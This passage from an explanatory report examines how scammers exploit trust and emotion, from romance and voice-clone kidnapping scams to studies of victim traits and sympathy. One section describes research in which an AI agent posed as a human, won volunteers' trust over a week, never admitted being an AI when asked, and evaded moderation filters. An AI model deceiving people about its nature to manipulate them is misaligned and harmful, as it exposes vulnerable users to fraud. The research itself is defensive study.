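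Closing a compound can also just move the operation elsewhere. Greig (2026), in *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered*, reports on charges against six people over fake investments in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. Prosecutors say the scheme moved to Madagascar after raids in Cambodia and took more than $516,000 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets. FBI agents gained access to over 3,000 devices there, but Madagascar sent many of the suspects to China before the investigation was complete. American officials also want to interview 15 workers who say the alleged ringleader trafficked and abused them. The officials believe Madagascar is holding those workers in jail.

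### When a language model builds the relationship

Most of the work in a scam compound is writing friendly messages, which language models do well. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they had used ChatGPT every day to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Raids make compounds more expensive to run, so they may speed up automation.

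The researchers then tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a week as part of a study of online relationships. One was actually an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in support. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Volunteers were to chat with each one for at least 15 minutes a day. Both the agent and the employee followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The agent also imitated a person's timing and typing.

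On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, with the clearest difference in emotional trust, and sent it most of their messages. They described it as a good listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive", much as Judy had described hers. A few became suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted an excuse and carried on.

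The comparison was not entirely fair to the human side, because university staff who chat as part of their job have neither the experience of real scammers nor the fear of punishment that drives many of them. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one of the apps. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The experiment shows that a model could win ordinary people's trust over a week, but not that it would take more money than a skilled swindler. However, both models are now old, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

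The researchers got the AI to pose as a person just by telling it to, without using a sad story to persuade it. In a separate test, they gave models from three companies the same role and asked each model in 100 separate sessions whether it was an AI, and none ever admitted it.

Automatic filters did no better. The researchers had a model write 250 week-long conversations of the kind that come before the request for money, had human experts check a sample for realism, and ran the conversations through three companies' moderation tools. One tool caught nearly all of a comparison set of tax scams, which contained open threats. None of the three correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations, and their few alarms were mistakes, such as flagging affectionate teasing as harassment. Each message was harmless when read alone. Gressel and colleagues suggest that filters track the whole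 conversation and look for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn to money.

### Why victims resist warnings

Most of Whitty's interviewees said that a friend or relative had told them they were being conned. Many were careful enough to ask for proof, but they asked the scammer, who supplied boarding passes, official-looking letters and news from the country where the lover was supposed to be. Helen believed she was paying the American government for a soldier's leave because she had a document that seemed to come from it.

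Attachment also affected how victims read the evidence. One woman noticed that her American general was apparently flying from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and she thought of the well-known Nigerian email frauds. When she asked him about it, he said a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and she accepted this. Whitty explains such cases by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. It was easier for the woman to end that discomfort by giving up her doubt than by giving up the man.

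A victim who accepts a warning loses both the money and the relationship. According to a research summary republished by the SCARS Institute, which supports scam victims, people struggled to let go even when they believed they had been deceived. Many of Whitty's interviewees went back after the police told them they had been scammed. In some cases the swindler confessed but said he had fallen in love with the victim during the fraud. In others, someone claiming to be a policeman in West Africa wrote that he had caught the culprit and could recover the money for a couple of thousand pounds. The FBI received more than 10,000 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025.

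### What interrupts the payments

The most encouraging evidence comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, in which agents find and contact people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 they reached 3,780 victims, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being defrauded. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a pension, and another was selling her house. Agents referred 38 people to a specialist because of the risk of suicide. The FBI estimates that it saved these victims $226 million that year, or about $60,000 each, but that figure depends on a guess about how much they would otherwise have sent, and there was no comparison group. Still, a stranger who knows the details of the fraud may be able to persuade a victim when family members can't, since the swindler has usually had months to prepare the victim for the family's warnings.

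The FBI also asks banks to freeze transfers after a fraud. In 2025 this stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in 3,900 cases, or 58 per cent. But many of those cases involved businesses that had paid a false invoice and noticed quickly. Among victims aged 60 or over, only 64 of the 642 cases concerned investment fraud. A freeze works if someone reports the fraud while the money is still in the account, and a victim who is in love with the scammer may not report it for a year.

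It is much less clear whether delays and warnings at the bank help. A delay gives a frightened or hurried customer time to call someone, so it would probably have helped Fiona, whose case happened in one weekend. It would do less for a victim who has been paying for months. Some of Whitty's interviewees treated a blocked transfer as one more obstacle between them and the person they loved, and looked for another way to send the money. A fair test would randomly delay some suspicious payments and follow the customers long enough to see whether they paid by another route.

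Social media companies could act earlier. Nearly 60 per cent of Americans who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*. The companies have little time to notice, because scammers soon move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the companies can't see the conversation. If a company removes a fake profile before then, the victim doesn't have to decide whether to believe a warning about someone they love.

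The FTC advises people never to send money to someone they haven't met in person. The advice is good partly because people can adopt it before they have a lover to judge. It would have protected Fiona. It helps less against pig-butchering, because those victims don't think they are sending money to anyone.

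## Cloned voices and fake family emergencies: exploiting distress in minutes

A grandmother who would never send money to someone she hasn't met may send it to a caller she believes is her grandson. People call this the grandparent scam. The scammer doesn't need months of daily messages, because his victim already loves the person he is pretending to be. But he has to get the money before she speaks to her real grandson, so he usually has hours at most.

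### What cloning adds to an old fraud

In the older version of the scam, the caller says he needs money for bail, a hospital bill or a car accident. He may have found names and places on social media or in a hacked email account. He doesn't sound like the relative he is impersonating, so he has to explain or disguise his voice. The City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams* mentions crying and a broken nose as excuses, and Emily Wu, a lawyer at the FTC, says some callers speak softly.

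Voice-cloning software can use a recording of someone speaking to say anything in that person's voice. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that the security company McAfee got an 85 per cent match from three seconds of speech, which a scammer can take from a video on Instagram or TikTok. In 2025 the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports tried six popular cloning products. Four let its researchers easily copy a voice from publicly available audio, and only required users to tick a box declaring that they had the legal right to do so.

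In testimony to the US Senate, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro (2026) asked how often his listeners had relied on a loved one's voice that day before sharing something valuable. He gave the example of a daughter who calls from college to ask for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all such calls are genuine, and a parent who demanded proof every time would be unbearable. Scammers who clone voices exploit the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which normally serves people well.

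### The call to Deborah Del Mastro

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran in Martinez, California, was having breakfast with her husband when she got a call from a local number. According to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), the caller asked whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks, then said that a Mexican drug cartel had taken her daughter Sarah, 37. Del Mastro then heard what she took for Sarah's voice, sobbing and apologising, until the man cut it off.

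He told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and ordered her to get dressed and leave the house. For about five and a half hours he sent the couple from place to place, and she wired $5,400 to Mexico. Arshad reports that he eventually said she would find Sarah at a grocery store. Sarah wasn't there. Del Mastro called Sarah and learned that she had been at work the whole time. In July, Del Mastro testified at *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older people.

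It is less certain that the voice was a clone. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) calls the AI "suspected" in its headline, and Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors* says that scammers had "apparently" cloned the voice. The inference is based on how the voice sounded to Sarah's mother. But an actress might have fooled her, because people sound less like themselves when they are sobbing and gasping, and the man's question about panic attacks had already led her to expect a daughter in distress.

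### What keeps the victim from checking

Victims who hear a familiar voice think they know who is calling before it occurs to them to ask, whether the voice comes from a machine or an actress. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people lower their guard when a voice resembles one they know. Victims can also attribute anything that sounds wrong to the caller's distress, much as they used to attribute it to the broken nose.

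A second speaker then takes over. The National Cybersecurity Alliance lists police officers and lawyers among the people callers impersonate, and in a fake kidnapping the second speaker poses as the kidnapper. The change of speaker gives the victim someone to obey, and it means the supposed relative has to speak for only a few seconds and can't be questioned.

The deadline leaves little time for doubt. In Roy's *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam*, Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, says that urgency and secrecy together push people into "fight or flight" and into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make.

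The demand for secrecy does the most damage because it keeps the victim from checking the story with family, which would end the fraud. Wu describes "grandchildren" who claim to be under a gag order or beg their grandparent not to tell their parents. A grandmother who calls the parents anyway feels she is betraying her grandchild. A caller posing as a kidnapper can enforce secrecy with a threat instead of guilt.

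Callers ask for wire transfers, cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash, which victims can rarely get back. Del Mastro checked the story the same day, but by then it was too late to recover the money.

### Fear for a child and pity for a stranger

The caller doesn't seem to have exploited Del Mastro's empathy in the way Amanda Riley exploited her readers'. Riley's donors gave what they could spare to a woman they didn't know, whereas Del Mastro believed she was about to lose her own child. "I was ready to do anything to save my daughter," she told Good Morning America. She might have paid just as quickly if the man had been believable but had never played her a voice.

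Her fear differs from personal distress too. In the Elaine experiment, women who were mainly uncomfortable left when they could. Del Mastro could have hung up, but that would have made her feel much worse, because Sarah would still have been in danger and she could no longer have heard what was happening. Affective empathy probably played some part, since hearing panic tends to make people panic, but the scam worked mainly through attachment and fear.

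Calmer reasoning wouldn't necessarily have saved her the money. Suppose a mother values her daughter's life at $10 million, an invented figure that is surely too low, and believes that $5,400 would free her if the call were real. If she can't check, then by the break-even formula, *b* / (*b* + *h*), paying is worthwhile unless more than about 99.95 per cent of such callers are lying. She would be right to pay even if only one call in 1,800 were real. Bloom's rational compassion would therefore lead her to pay, just as terror does. She could change the calculation by phoning Sarah, which takes a minute, so the caller has to make phoning seem dangerous.

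Swindlers can also use cloned voices without telling a story about someone in distress. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with fakes of his company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Arshad, he suspected fraud at first but put his doubts aside because he recognised the people on the call.

### Whether listeners can hear a clone

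Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial product. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told these listeners that some of the voices were artificial. The table shows the median listener's result.

| The two clips | Pairs judged to be one person |
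|---|---|
| Same person, both real | 100% |
| Same person, one clip cloned | 83% |
| Two real people with similar voices | 11% |

These figures roughly measure how much cloning adds to the grandparent scam. Listeners were about nine times as likely to hear a match when the speaker was the right person as when it was a similar-sounding stranger, so recognising a voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. They were only about 1.2 times as likely to hear a match when the speaker was the right person as when it was a clone.

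Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or generated by AI. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones, and a fifth of them did no better on the clones than guessing. At these average rates, a listener who heard 100 real voices and 100 clones would accept about 67 of the real voices and 39 of the clones as real. So 37 per cent of the voices she accepted would be fake, compared with 50 per cent if she accepted them all.

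Earlier experiments had found accuracies of 70, 73 and 80 per cent, but with less advanced clones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human, though they didn't rate artificial voices overall as more human than real ones. Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't make them better at spotting it.

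The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiments judged strangers' voices, and a mother knows her daughter's voice far better. But the listeners were calm, had nothing to do except listen, and in the second experiment knew that some voices were fake. It isn't clear which difference matters more. The clips averaged about five seconds, which is probably close to how much of the voice a victim hears in a fake kidnapping call.

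### How common these calls are

The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints linked to AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026). Those losses were about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime that year. People aged 60 or over accounted for $352 million of the AI-linked losses, according to Fox News' *Grandparents are identity theft’s biggest payday* (2026).

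None of these figures is a count of cloned-voice scams. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) describes the complaints as ones that mention AI, which can mean a fake video endorsement or a well-written message. Losses average about $40,000 per complaint, more than seven times what Del Mastro lost, so much of the money probably went to other kinds of fraud. The FTC (2026) puts reported losses to all imposter scams at $3.5 billion for 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, but that total includes losses to people posing as banks and officials.

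Surveys reach scam victims who never file a complaint. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and 12 per cent of the scams that people described involved AI or a deepfake. In *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, the consumer advocate Ben Winters (2026) estimates true losses at 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, or at least twice Gallup's total. These estimates differ too much to support a precise claim about any one kind of call.

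Victims also can't reliably tell whether a caller used AI. Some don't realise that a voice was artificial, and others may mistake a good human impression for AI. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who got a call from someone who sounded like his wife, saying that she had forgotten her wallet and needed the credit card to buy petrol. His wife was at home with him and drives an electric car, so he knew the call was fake, but he could only guess whether the caller had used a deepfake or a voice filter.

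### Calling back and safe words

In November 2026 the FTC warned about callers who imitate grandchildren. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the agency says that scammers can fake both voices and video, and that families should pause and verify the story. The usual way is to call the relative on a number the family already has, so nobody has to judge whether a voice is real. A scammer can copy the relative's voice fairly easily, but to answer the relative's phone he would have to take over the number or steal the phone.

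The fraud fails if the target calls the relative and the relative answers. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter crying, and a man demanded $1 million and then $50,000. She reached her daughter before paying, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter’s Voice* (2023). An unanswered call is much less useful, because the relative could be kidnapped or just in a meeting. The FTC therefore suggests in a 2023 leaflet that people also call another family member. A colleague at the relative's workplace could serve the same purpose.

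Getting a terrified person to make the call is harder. Del Mastro described herself as "usually very good in a crisis", and her husband was with her as they drove around. A companion can text the daughter while the scammer keeps the parent talking, but only if the companion has doubts or is in the habit of checking.

Hyun and witnesses at the Senate hearing also recommend a safe word, which a family agrees on in advance and never posts online. Cloning software can reproduce a person's voice but not what that person knows. A safe word therefore suits the classic grandparent scam, in which the "grandson" stays on the line long enough for his grandmother to ask for it. In a fake kidnapping, the "daughter" is off the line before anyone can ask. The supposed kidnapper may refuse to put her back on, but a real one might too, so a refusal doesn't show that the call is fake. A real grandson who has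 just crashed a car could also forget the word, so a wrong answer is a reason to call him back rather than refuse to help.

Questions with long answers may help in a similar way. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, 30 listeners had a median accuracy of 57 per cent on scripted clips and 77 per cent on unscripted ones, although the researchers couldn't separate this difference from the effect of the clips' length. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, but this is risky for a frightened parent because it gives the caller more time to frighten her.

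People can follow rules about payment without judging whether the voice is real. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, points out in *Spoil your grandkids, not scammers* that gift cards usually won't help someone who is really in need. Wu describes how some swindlers now get round such rules by sending someone to the door for cash. A demand for quick, secret, untraceable payment is also a weaker warning sign in a fake kidnapping, because a real kidnapper would want the same.

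Families can prepare for a request for secrecy before any call comes. A grandson can tell his grandmother that he wants her to phone his parents if he ever seems to be asking her to keep something from them. Then she doesn't have to choose between checking his story and keeping her promise to him while someone is crying on the line.

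## Who falls for fraud, and whether empathy predicts it

If fraudsters exploit empathy, more empathetic people should lose money to fraud more often. Researchers could test this by measuring people's empathy and then tracking their losses over the following years, but hardly anyone seems to have done so. Studies of fraud victims usually measure age, education and traits such as impulsivity, and most ask about past losses.

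### From the first contact to the complaint

People appear in complaint statistics only if a swindler reaches them and they respond, pay and tell the authorities. Groups can differ at any of these steps. Suppose a researcher watched 10,000 younger and 10,000 older people for a year and saw the following (all figures are invented).

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Heard from a swindler | 8,000 | 5,000 |
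| Responded | 800 | 500 |
| Paid | 80 | 100 |
| Complained to the authorities | 8 | 5 |

Younger people look 60 per cent more vulnerable than older people in the complaints, but older people would look 25 per cent more vulnerable in a survey that asked everyone about losses. Among those who heard from a swindler, older people were twice as likely to pay. Researchers need this comparison among people who were contacted to find out whether empathy makes people give in more easily, but it is the hardest to make because people don't keep count of the scams they ignore.

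*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes a field experiment that recorded the early steps of a scam. Researchers contacted 644 older people in the name of a made-up government agency, and 441 neither answered the phone nor called in. Another 97 engaged but questioned whether the agency was genuine. The remaining 106, or 16.4 per cent, raised no doubts or gave away personal information. The sceptics had the highest cognitive scores, about a quarter of a standard deviation above those who never engaged, and the lowest rate of dementia. People who missed the call were safe without having to judge whether it was genuine, so a study that compares victims with everyone else puts them in the same group as the sceptics.

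Findings about age and fraud depend on the data used. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues, describes an American survey and a survey of nearly 30,000 Europeans that both found the most victims among people aged 35 to 54. However, 20 years of payment records seized by investigators from mail-fraud businesses show that older victims were more likely to respond to another scam. Those records cover only people who had already paid once, and they exclude frauds that reach people through social media.

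Researchers disagree about whether reporting makes older people look more or less vulnerable than they are. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that older people report fewer losses than they suffer, because a loss threatens their independence or because they never realise what happened. *Spot the Scam* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that older people seem more vulnerable because they are more likely to report. Perhaps both are right about different data, since someone might readily tell the FTC about a suspicious phone call but hide a large loss from their children.

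Whitty (2019), in *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood*, surveyed 11,780 British adults who all said they had come across an online scam. This partly avoided the problem that some people escape fraud only because they never encounter it. Of those surveyed, 1,057 had lost money to an online scam. Victims tended to be older, although younger people did more of the online activities that expose people to fraud.

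Differences in who reports fraud could also bias the evidence about empathy. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* links the low reporting of romance scams to embarrassment, but victims who worry about the swindler's next target have an extra reason to report. If they complain more often, the victims in complaint records will be kinder, on average, than victims overall.

### Whether victims are kinder people

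The same British survey provides the best available test of the simple prediction. *Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2016) compared 200 victims of romance scams with the 10,723 people who had never lost money to a mass-marketing fraud. Because romance scammers often ask the victim to help someone, Whitty expected victims to score higher on kindness, but they scored lower, by a statistically significant margin. The kindness questions covered things like going out of one's way to cheer people up, helping a neighbour in the past month and phoning friends who are ill, so they measured something close to empathic concern.

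This counts against the simple view, but it doesn't show that kindness protects anyone. Victims filled in the questionnaire after the fraud, so the fraud itself may have affected their answers. Romance scammers isolate people from their friends, and a woman who has lost touch with her friends won't phone them when they are ill. Whitty also suggests that less kind people may have fewer friends to look over a suspicious profile.

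The result for kindness is also hard to interpret because Whitty entered all the traits into one model, including trust in other people, which was associated with being a victim. The model therefore compares kinder and less kind people who are equally trusting. If kind people tend to trust others more, and trusting people are easier to defraud, kind people could lose money as often as anyone else and still look safer in this model.

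Other studies of personality don't suggest that victims are unusually soft-hearted. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* compared older Canadians who had and hadn't fallen for fraud. It found that victims were less conscientious and scored lower on honesty and humility, but found no difference in agreeableness. The researchers suggest that honest people dislike a deal that seems unfair, whereas less honest people may see a chance to get ahead. That explanation would fit investment fraud better than a plea from a sick child.

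People who are good at manipulating others aren't necessarily safe from fraud either. Some studies have found that narcissistic people are more likely to trust or answer scam emails, while others have found no link between phishing and the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), according to PsyPost's *Dark Triad personalities may be easier to scam than you’d think*.

One study, *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?*, measured empathy directly, but in fraudsters rather than victims. It compared 34 fraudsters in a Chinese prison with 31 people recruited online. The fraudsters scored about half a standard deviation higher on perspective-taking, a form of cognitive empathy, and were better at recognising fearful faces. This fits the idea that fraudsters use cognitive empathy to choose their words. But they also rated themselves less psychopathic than the comparison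 group did, so they may simply have been describing themselves favourably.

Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to measure victims' empathy directly. Recent research has concentrated on related questions. Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,918 people about how preferences for trust and fairness relate to the risk of financial exploitation. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) asked which beliefs about the world are associated with falling for fraud. In *Do older adults’ “routine activities” increase fraud risk?*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked at how older people spend their time.

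### Impulsivity and knowledge of money

Impulsivity has been a better predictor of who falls for fraud than kindness. In both of Whitty's analyses, victims scored higher on sensation seeking and on urgency, a tendency to act rashly when emotions run high. They also had a more addictive disposition. Several other surveys, including two with more than 6,000 people each, have linked weak self-control to being defrauded.

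Even so, personality predicts rather little. Whitty measured the fit of each model with Nagelkerke's R², which is 0 if the model does no better than giving everyone the same risk and 1 if it predicts perfectly. For online fraud in general, R² was 0.098 for the model using personality, age and education, 0.073 for the model using online habits, and 0.125 for the model combining everything. The model for romance scams fit much better, at 0.354, perhaps because it covered a single type of fraud and included more traits.

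Impulsive people also spent more time on the online activities that expose people to scams, so they may have been defrauded more often partly because they met more swindlers. In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, Whitty asked 261 people to tell fake dating profiles from real ones. Impulsive people did better, as did people who took longer to answer. Impulsive people may be able to recognise a fake profile when asked to look for one, but still act too fast when they aren't looking.

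Financial literacy protects people from fraud less than one might expect. Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes reports on personal finance, withdrew $50,000 in cash to hand to a stranger because callers posing as officials had told her she was a suspect in serious crimes. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* describes two teams that used the same survey of Chinese households. One found that financially literate people were better at detecting fraud, but the other found that people with the least and the most financial literacy were the most likely to be victims. Among more than 6,000 Spaniards, financially literate people encountered more fraudulent offers and were no better protected against them.

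Overconfidence may explain some of this. Many frauds also have little to do with financial knowledge; understanding compound interest doesn't help someone decide whether a caller works for the government. Knowing about particular scams may be more useful. *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (2026) reports that when researchers asked people to list types of fraud, those who mentioned scams based on threats were less likely to have lost money.

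### Ageing and judgement

In most of the studies above, people were questioned only once, so the results can't show whether a trait came before the loss. Some studies of ageing follow people for years. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes how Patricia Boyle and colleagues asked 935 older people without dementia five questions, such as whether they listened to sales pitches and whether they recognised that older people are vulnerable to fraud. The researchers then tested their memory and thinking every year. About 150 developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal for their age.

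Each one-point drop in scam awareness was associated with a 56 per cent higher risk of Alzheimer's dementia (margin of error 21 to 101 per cent), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*. The same drop was associated with a 47 per cent higher risk of mild cognitive impairment (Lincoln Daily News, 2019). Researchers also examined the brains of 264 participants who had died and found more of the changes typical of Alzheimer's disease in those who had been less aware of scams.

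Boyle thinks that declining scam awareness may be a very early sign of Alzheimer's disease. But nobody checked whether people who scored low on scam awareness had lost money to fraud. One of the questions could also measure politeness, since some people listen to a sales pitch because they feel rude hanging up.

In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, researchers tracked people's cognition for about five and a half years and then measured their susceptibility to scams. Faster decline predicted greater susceptibility, and the link was almost unchanged among the 334 people with no sign of impairment. Financial records suggest that problems with money can start early. In a study of more than 80,000 people, those later diagnosed with dementia had begun missing payments about six years before the diagnosis.

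This probably explains why some older people become easier to defraud, but it can't explain most fraud. Only about a quarter of people aged 80 to 84 have mild cognitive impairment, and many victims are in their thirties and forties.

One experiment on age comes close to testing how people respond to a false plea. Younger and older adults judged whether people making emotional pleas were telling the truth, and could donate money to them. Some of the pleaders were murderers who were lying. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reports that older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and that this tendency was associated with larger donations to the liars. Yet overall the two age groups gave the murderers similar amounts, about $31. The researchers compare this with other work in which older adults felt more empathy for people in pain than younger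 adults did but offered no more help. The experiment doesn't show why the older adults' greater trust didn't lead them to give more.

### The arousal experiment

If swindlers mainly need their victims to be worked up, pity is only one of the feelings they can use. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested this with 231 people, about half aged 30 to 40 and the rest 65 to 85. Everyone played a computer game in which they pressed a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it.

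The researchers had rigged the game. In one version, players lost around $5 early in each round and then gradually won money, to the sound of clapping or a cash register. In another, they won early and then gradually lost, to booing or a buzzer. In a third, calmer version, they won or lost very little and heard no sounds. After each of the eight rounds, players looked at an advertisement that the FTC had found misleading. One was for a charity, and the others were for things such as a diet pill and a sound amplifier. Players rated on seven-point scales how much they believed each advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the item if cost didn't matter.

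Excited players and upset players were both more willing to buy than calm ones, but they did not find the advertisements more believable. Among upset players, willingness to buy rose by about 0.3 points for each extra point of arousal and by about 0.5 points for each point their mood worsened. The effect of arousal did not differ significantly between the two age groups.

These results come only from the approximately 60 per cent of players whom the game affected as the researchers intended. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but dropping people afterwards can undo that. For example, people who get worked up about a rigged game may also be quicker to want a diet pill. Kircanski and colleagues found no differences in background between the players they kept and those they dropped, but the effect was weaker when they included everyone. The experiment also didn't involve any actual purchases.

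If the effect is real, failing to check the story may not fully explain why people fall for fraud. The aroused players were no more credulous than the calm ones, but they were more willing to act on what they believed. A grandmother on the phone with a scammer may have the same doubts she would have when calm and pay anyway. Kircanski and colleagues recommend waiting until the feeling has passed, which could help even someone who never finds out whether the story was true.

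### Bad moments

Some of the risk comes from a person's circumstances at the time. Hanoch and colleagues describe interviews in which people who had paid swindlers with gift cards said the call came when they were busy at work, just waking up, short of money or rushing to an appointment. *Mental States*, based on 18 interviews, separates the traits, experience and motives that victims already had from the biases and emotions that fraudsters strengthened during the fraud. The victims' main motives were making money and filling spare time, neither of which involves helping anyone.

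Debt seems to make people more willing to accept a doubtful offer. Among nearly 1,400 North Americans who had reported a fraud, those who couldn't have covered a $2,000 emergency were more likely to have fallen for get-rich-quick schemes. But fraud also makes people poorer, so a survey of past victims can't show how much of the hardship came first. The same problem applies to depression and loneliness, which fraud can also cause.

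Brain injury can remove some of a person's defences against fraud. In *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury*, clinicians describe scammers who took advantage of brain-injured clients' generosity and invented a shared trauma. This is among the clearest evidence that scammers exploit their victims' kindness, although it rests on clinicians' impressions. The clients also wanted to feel loved and had trouble spotting warning signs. One therapist admitted to getting "sucked in" as well.

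Bereavement could raise the risk of fraud in several ways without making a person more empathetic. A widow may join a dating site, have a life-insurance payment to lose, and no longer live with the husband she would have asked about a strange message.

A commentary on the review, quoted in Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, urges researchers to study how "exploitable moments" arise instead of drawing up fixed profiles of people at risk. This approach would also suit research on empathy. A good study would measure empathic concern and personal distress separately, before any fraud, and then record which scams reached people and how they responded. Empathy might well predict losses to sham charities even if it doesn't predict losses to fake investments. So far, there is little evidence that empathetic people lose more money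 to fraud in general. The evidence that agitated and hurried people do is better, though still not strong.

People can also be lucky enough to have someone calmer nearby who steps in. Hanoch and colleagues describe a 46-year-old dentist who got a call, apparently from the local police, saying that officers were on their way to arrest him for missing jury duty. He had in fact forgotten a summons. He bought $400 in gift cards and read the codes out over the phone. When he went back into the shop for another $400, a sales clerk took him aside and told him to hang up. The clerk may have known no more about fraud than the dentist did, but was not being threatened with arrest.

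## Sympathy for a victim turned into harm to others

Amanda Riley's donors lost only their own money. But people who feel sorry for someone can also give away what belongs to others, such as a place in a queue, or want somebody punished on the victim's behalf. This can happen even when the victim is real and nobody has lied.

### A place on the waiting list

In 1995 Daniel Batson, who ran the Elaine experiment, and three colleagues tested whether concern could make people unfair. They played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old waiting for help from a charity. Participants could then move Sheri into the group that would get help immediately. The researchers explained that this would delay help for children above her on the list, who had waited longer, needed it more or had less time to live. The researchers had invented Sheri and the charity, but participants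 didn't know that.

Before the interview, the researchers had asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and the others to listen objectively. Seventy-three per cent of those who imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of the objective listeners. In another experiment, participants had to give one worker a pleasant task and another an unpleasant one. Those who felt for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, although they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral.

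These results complicate the view that people can care and still check the story, because checking would not have helped here. Participants already knew that other children needed the help more, but they had imagined only Sheri's feelings.

The listeners told to stay objective may be the unusual ones. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, pooled experiments that used such instructions. Telling people to stay objective reduced their concern compared with giving them no instructions, but telling them to imagine someone's feelings did not significantly increase it. If the same was true of the people who heard Sheri, 73 per cent is roughly what to expect from people who listen to a sick child without any instructions. This is uncertain because Batson's group gave every participant instructions.

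A real case in 2013 was less clear-cut. Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, was dying of cystic fibrosis and needed new lungs. The national rules offered adult lungs to every adult on the waiting list before any child under 12. Her parents went to court, and a federal judge ordered an exception. Good Morning America reported that the judge had found the age rule discriminatory, and that the transplant database then held two records for Sarah, one with a false birthday so that the system would treat her as a 12-year-old. It also reported that the transplant network soon agreed to let a review board consider other young children case by case. Sympathy for one girl may have helped to correct a rule that was unfair to others like her. But the court order didn't increase the supply of lungs, so if Sarah got a pair, somebody whom the news hadn't named or pictured would wait longer.

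### Hot sauce for a rival

People who moved Sheri up the list didn't want to hurt the other children. But Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, psychologists at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014) that empathy can even lead people to be aggressive towards someone who has not provoked them.

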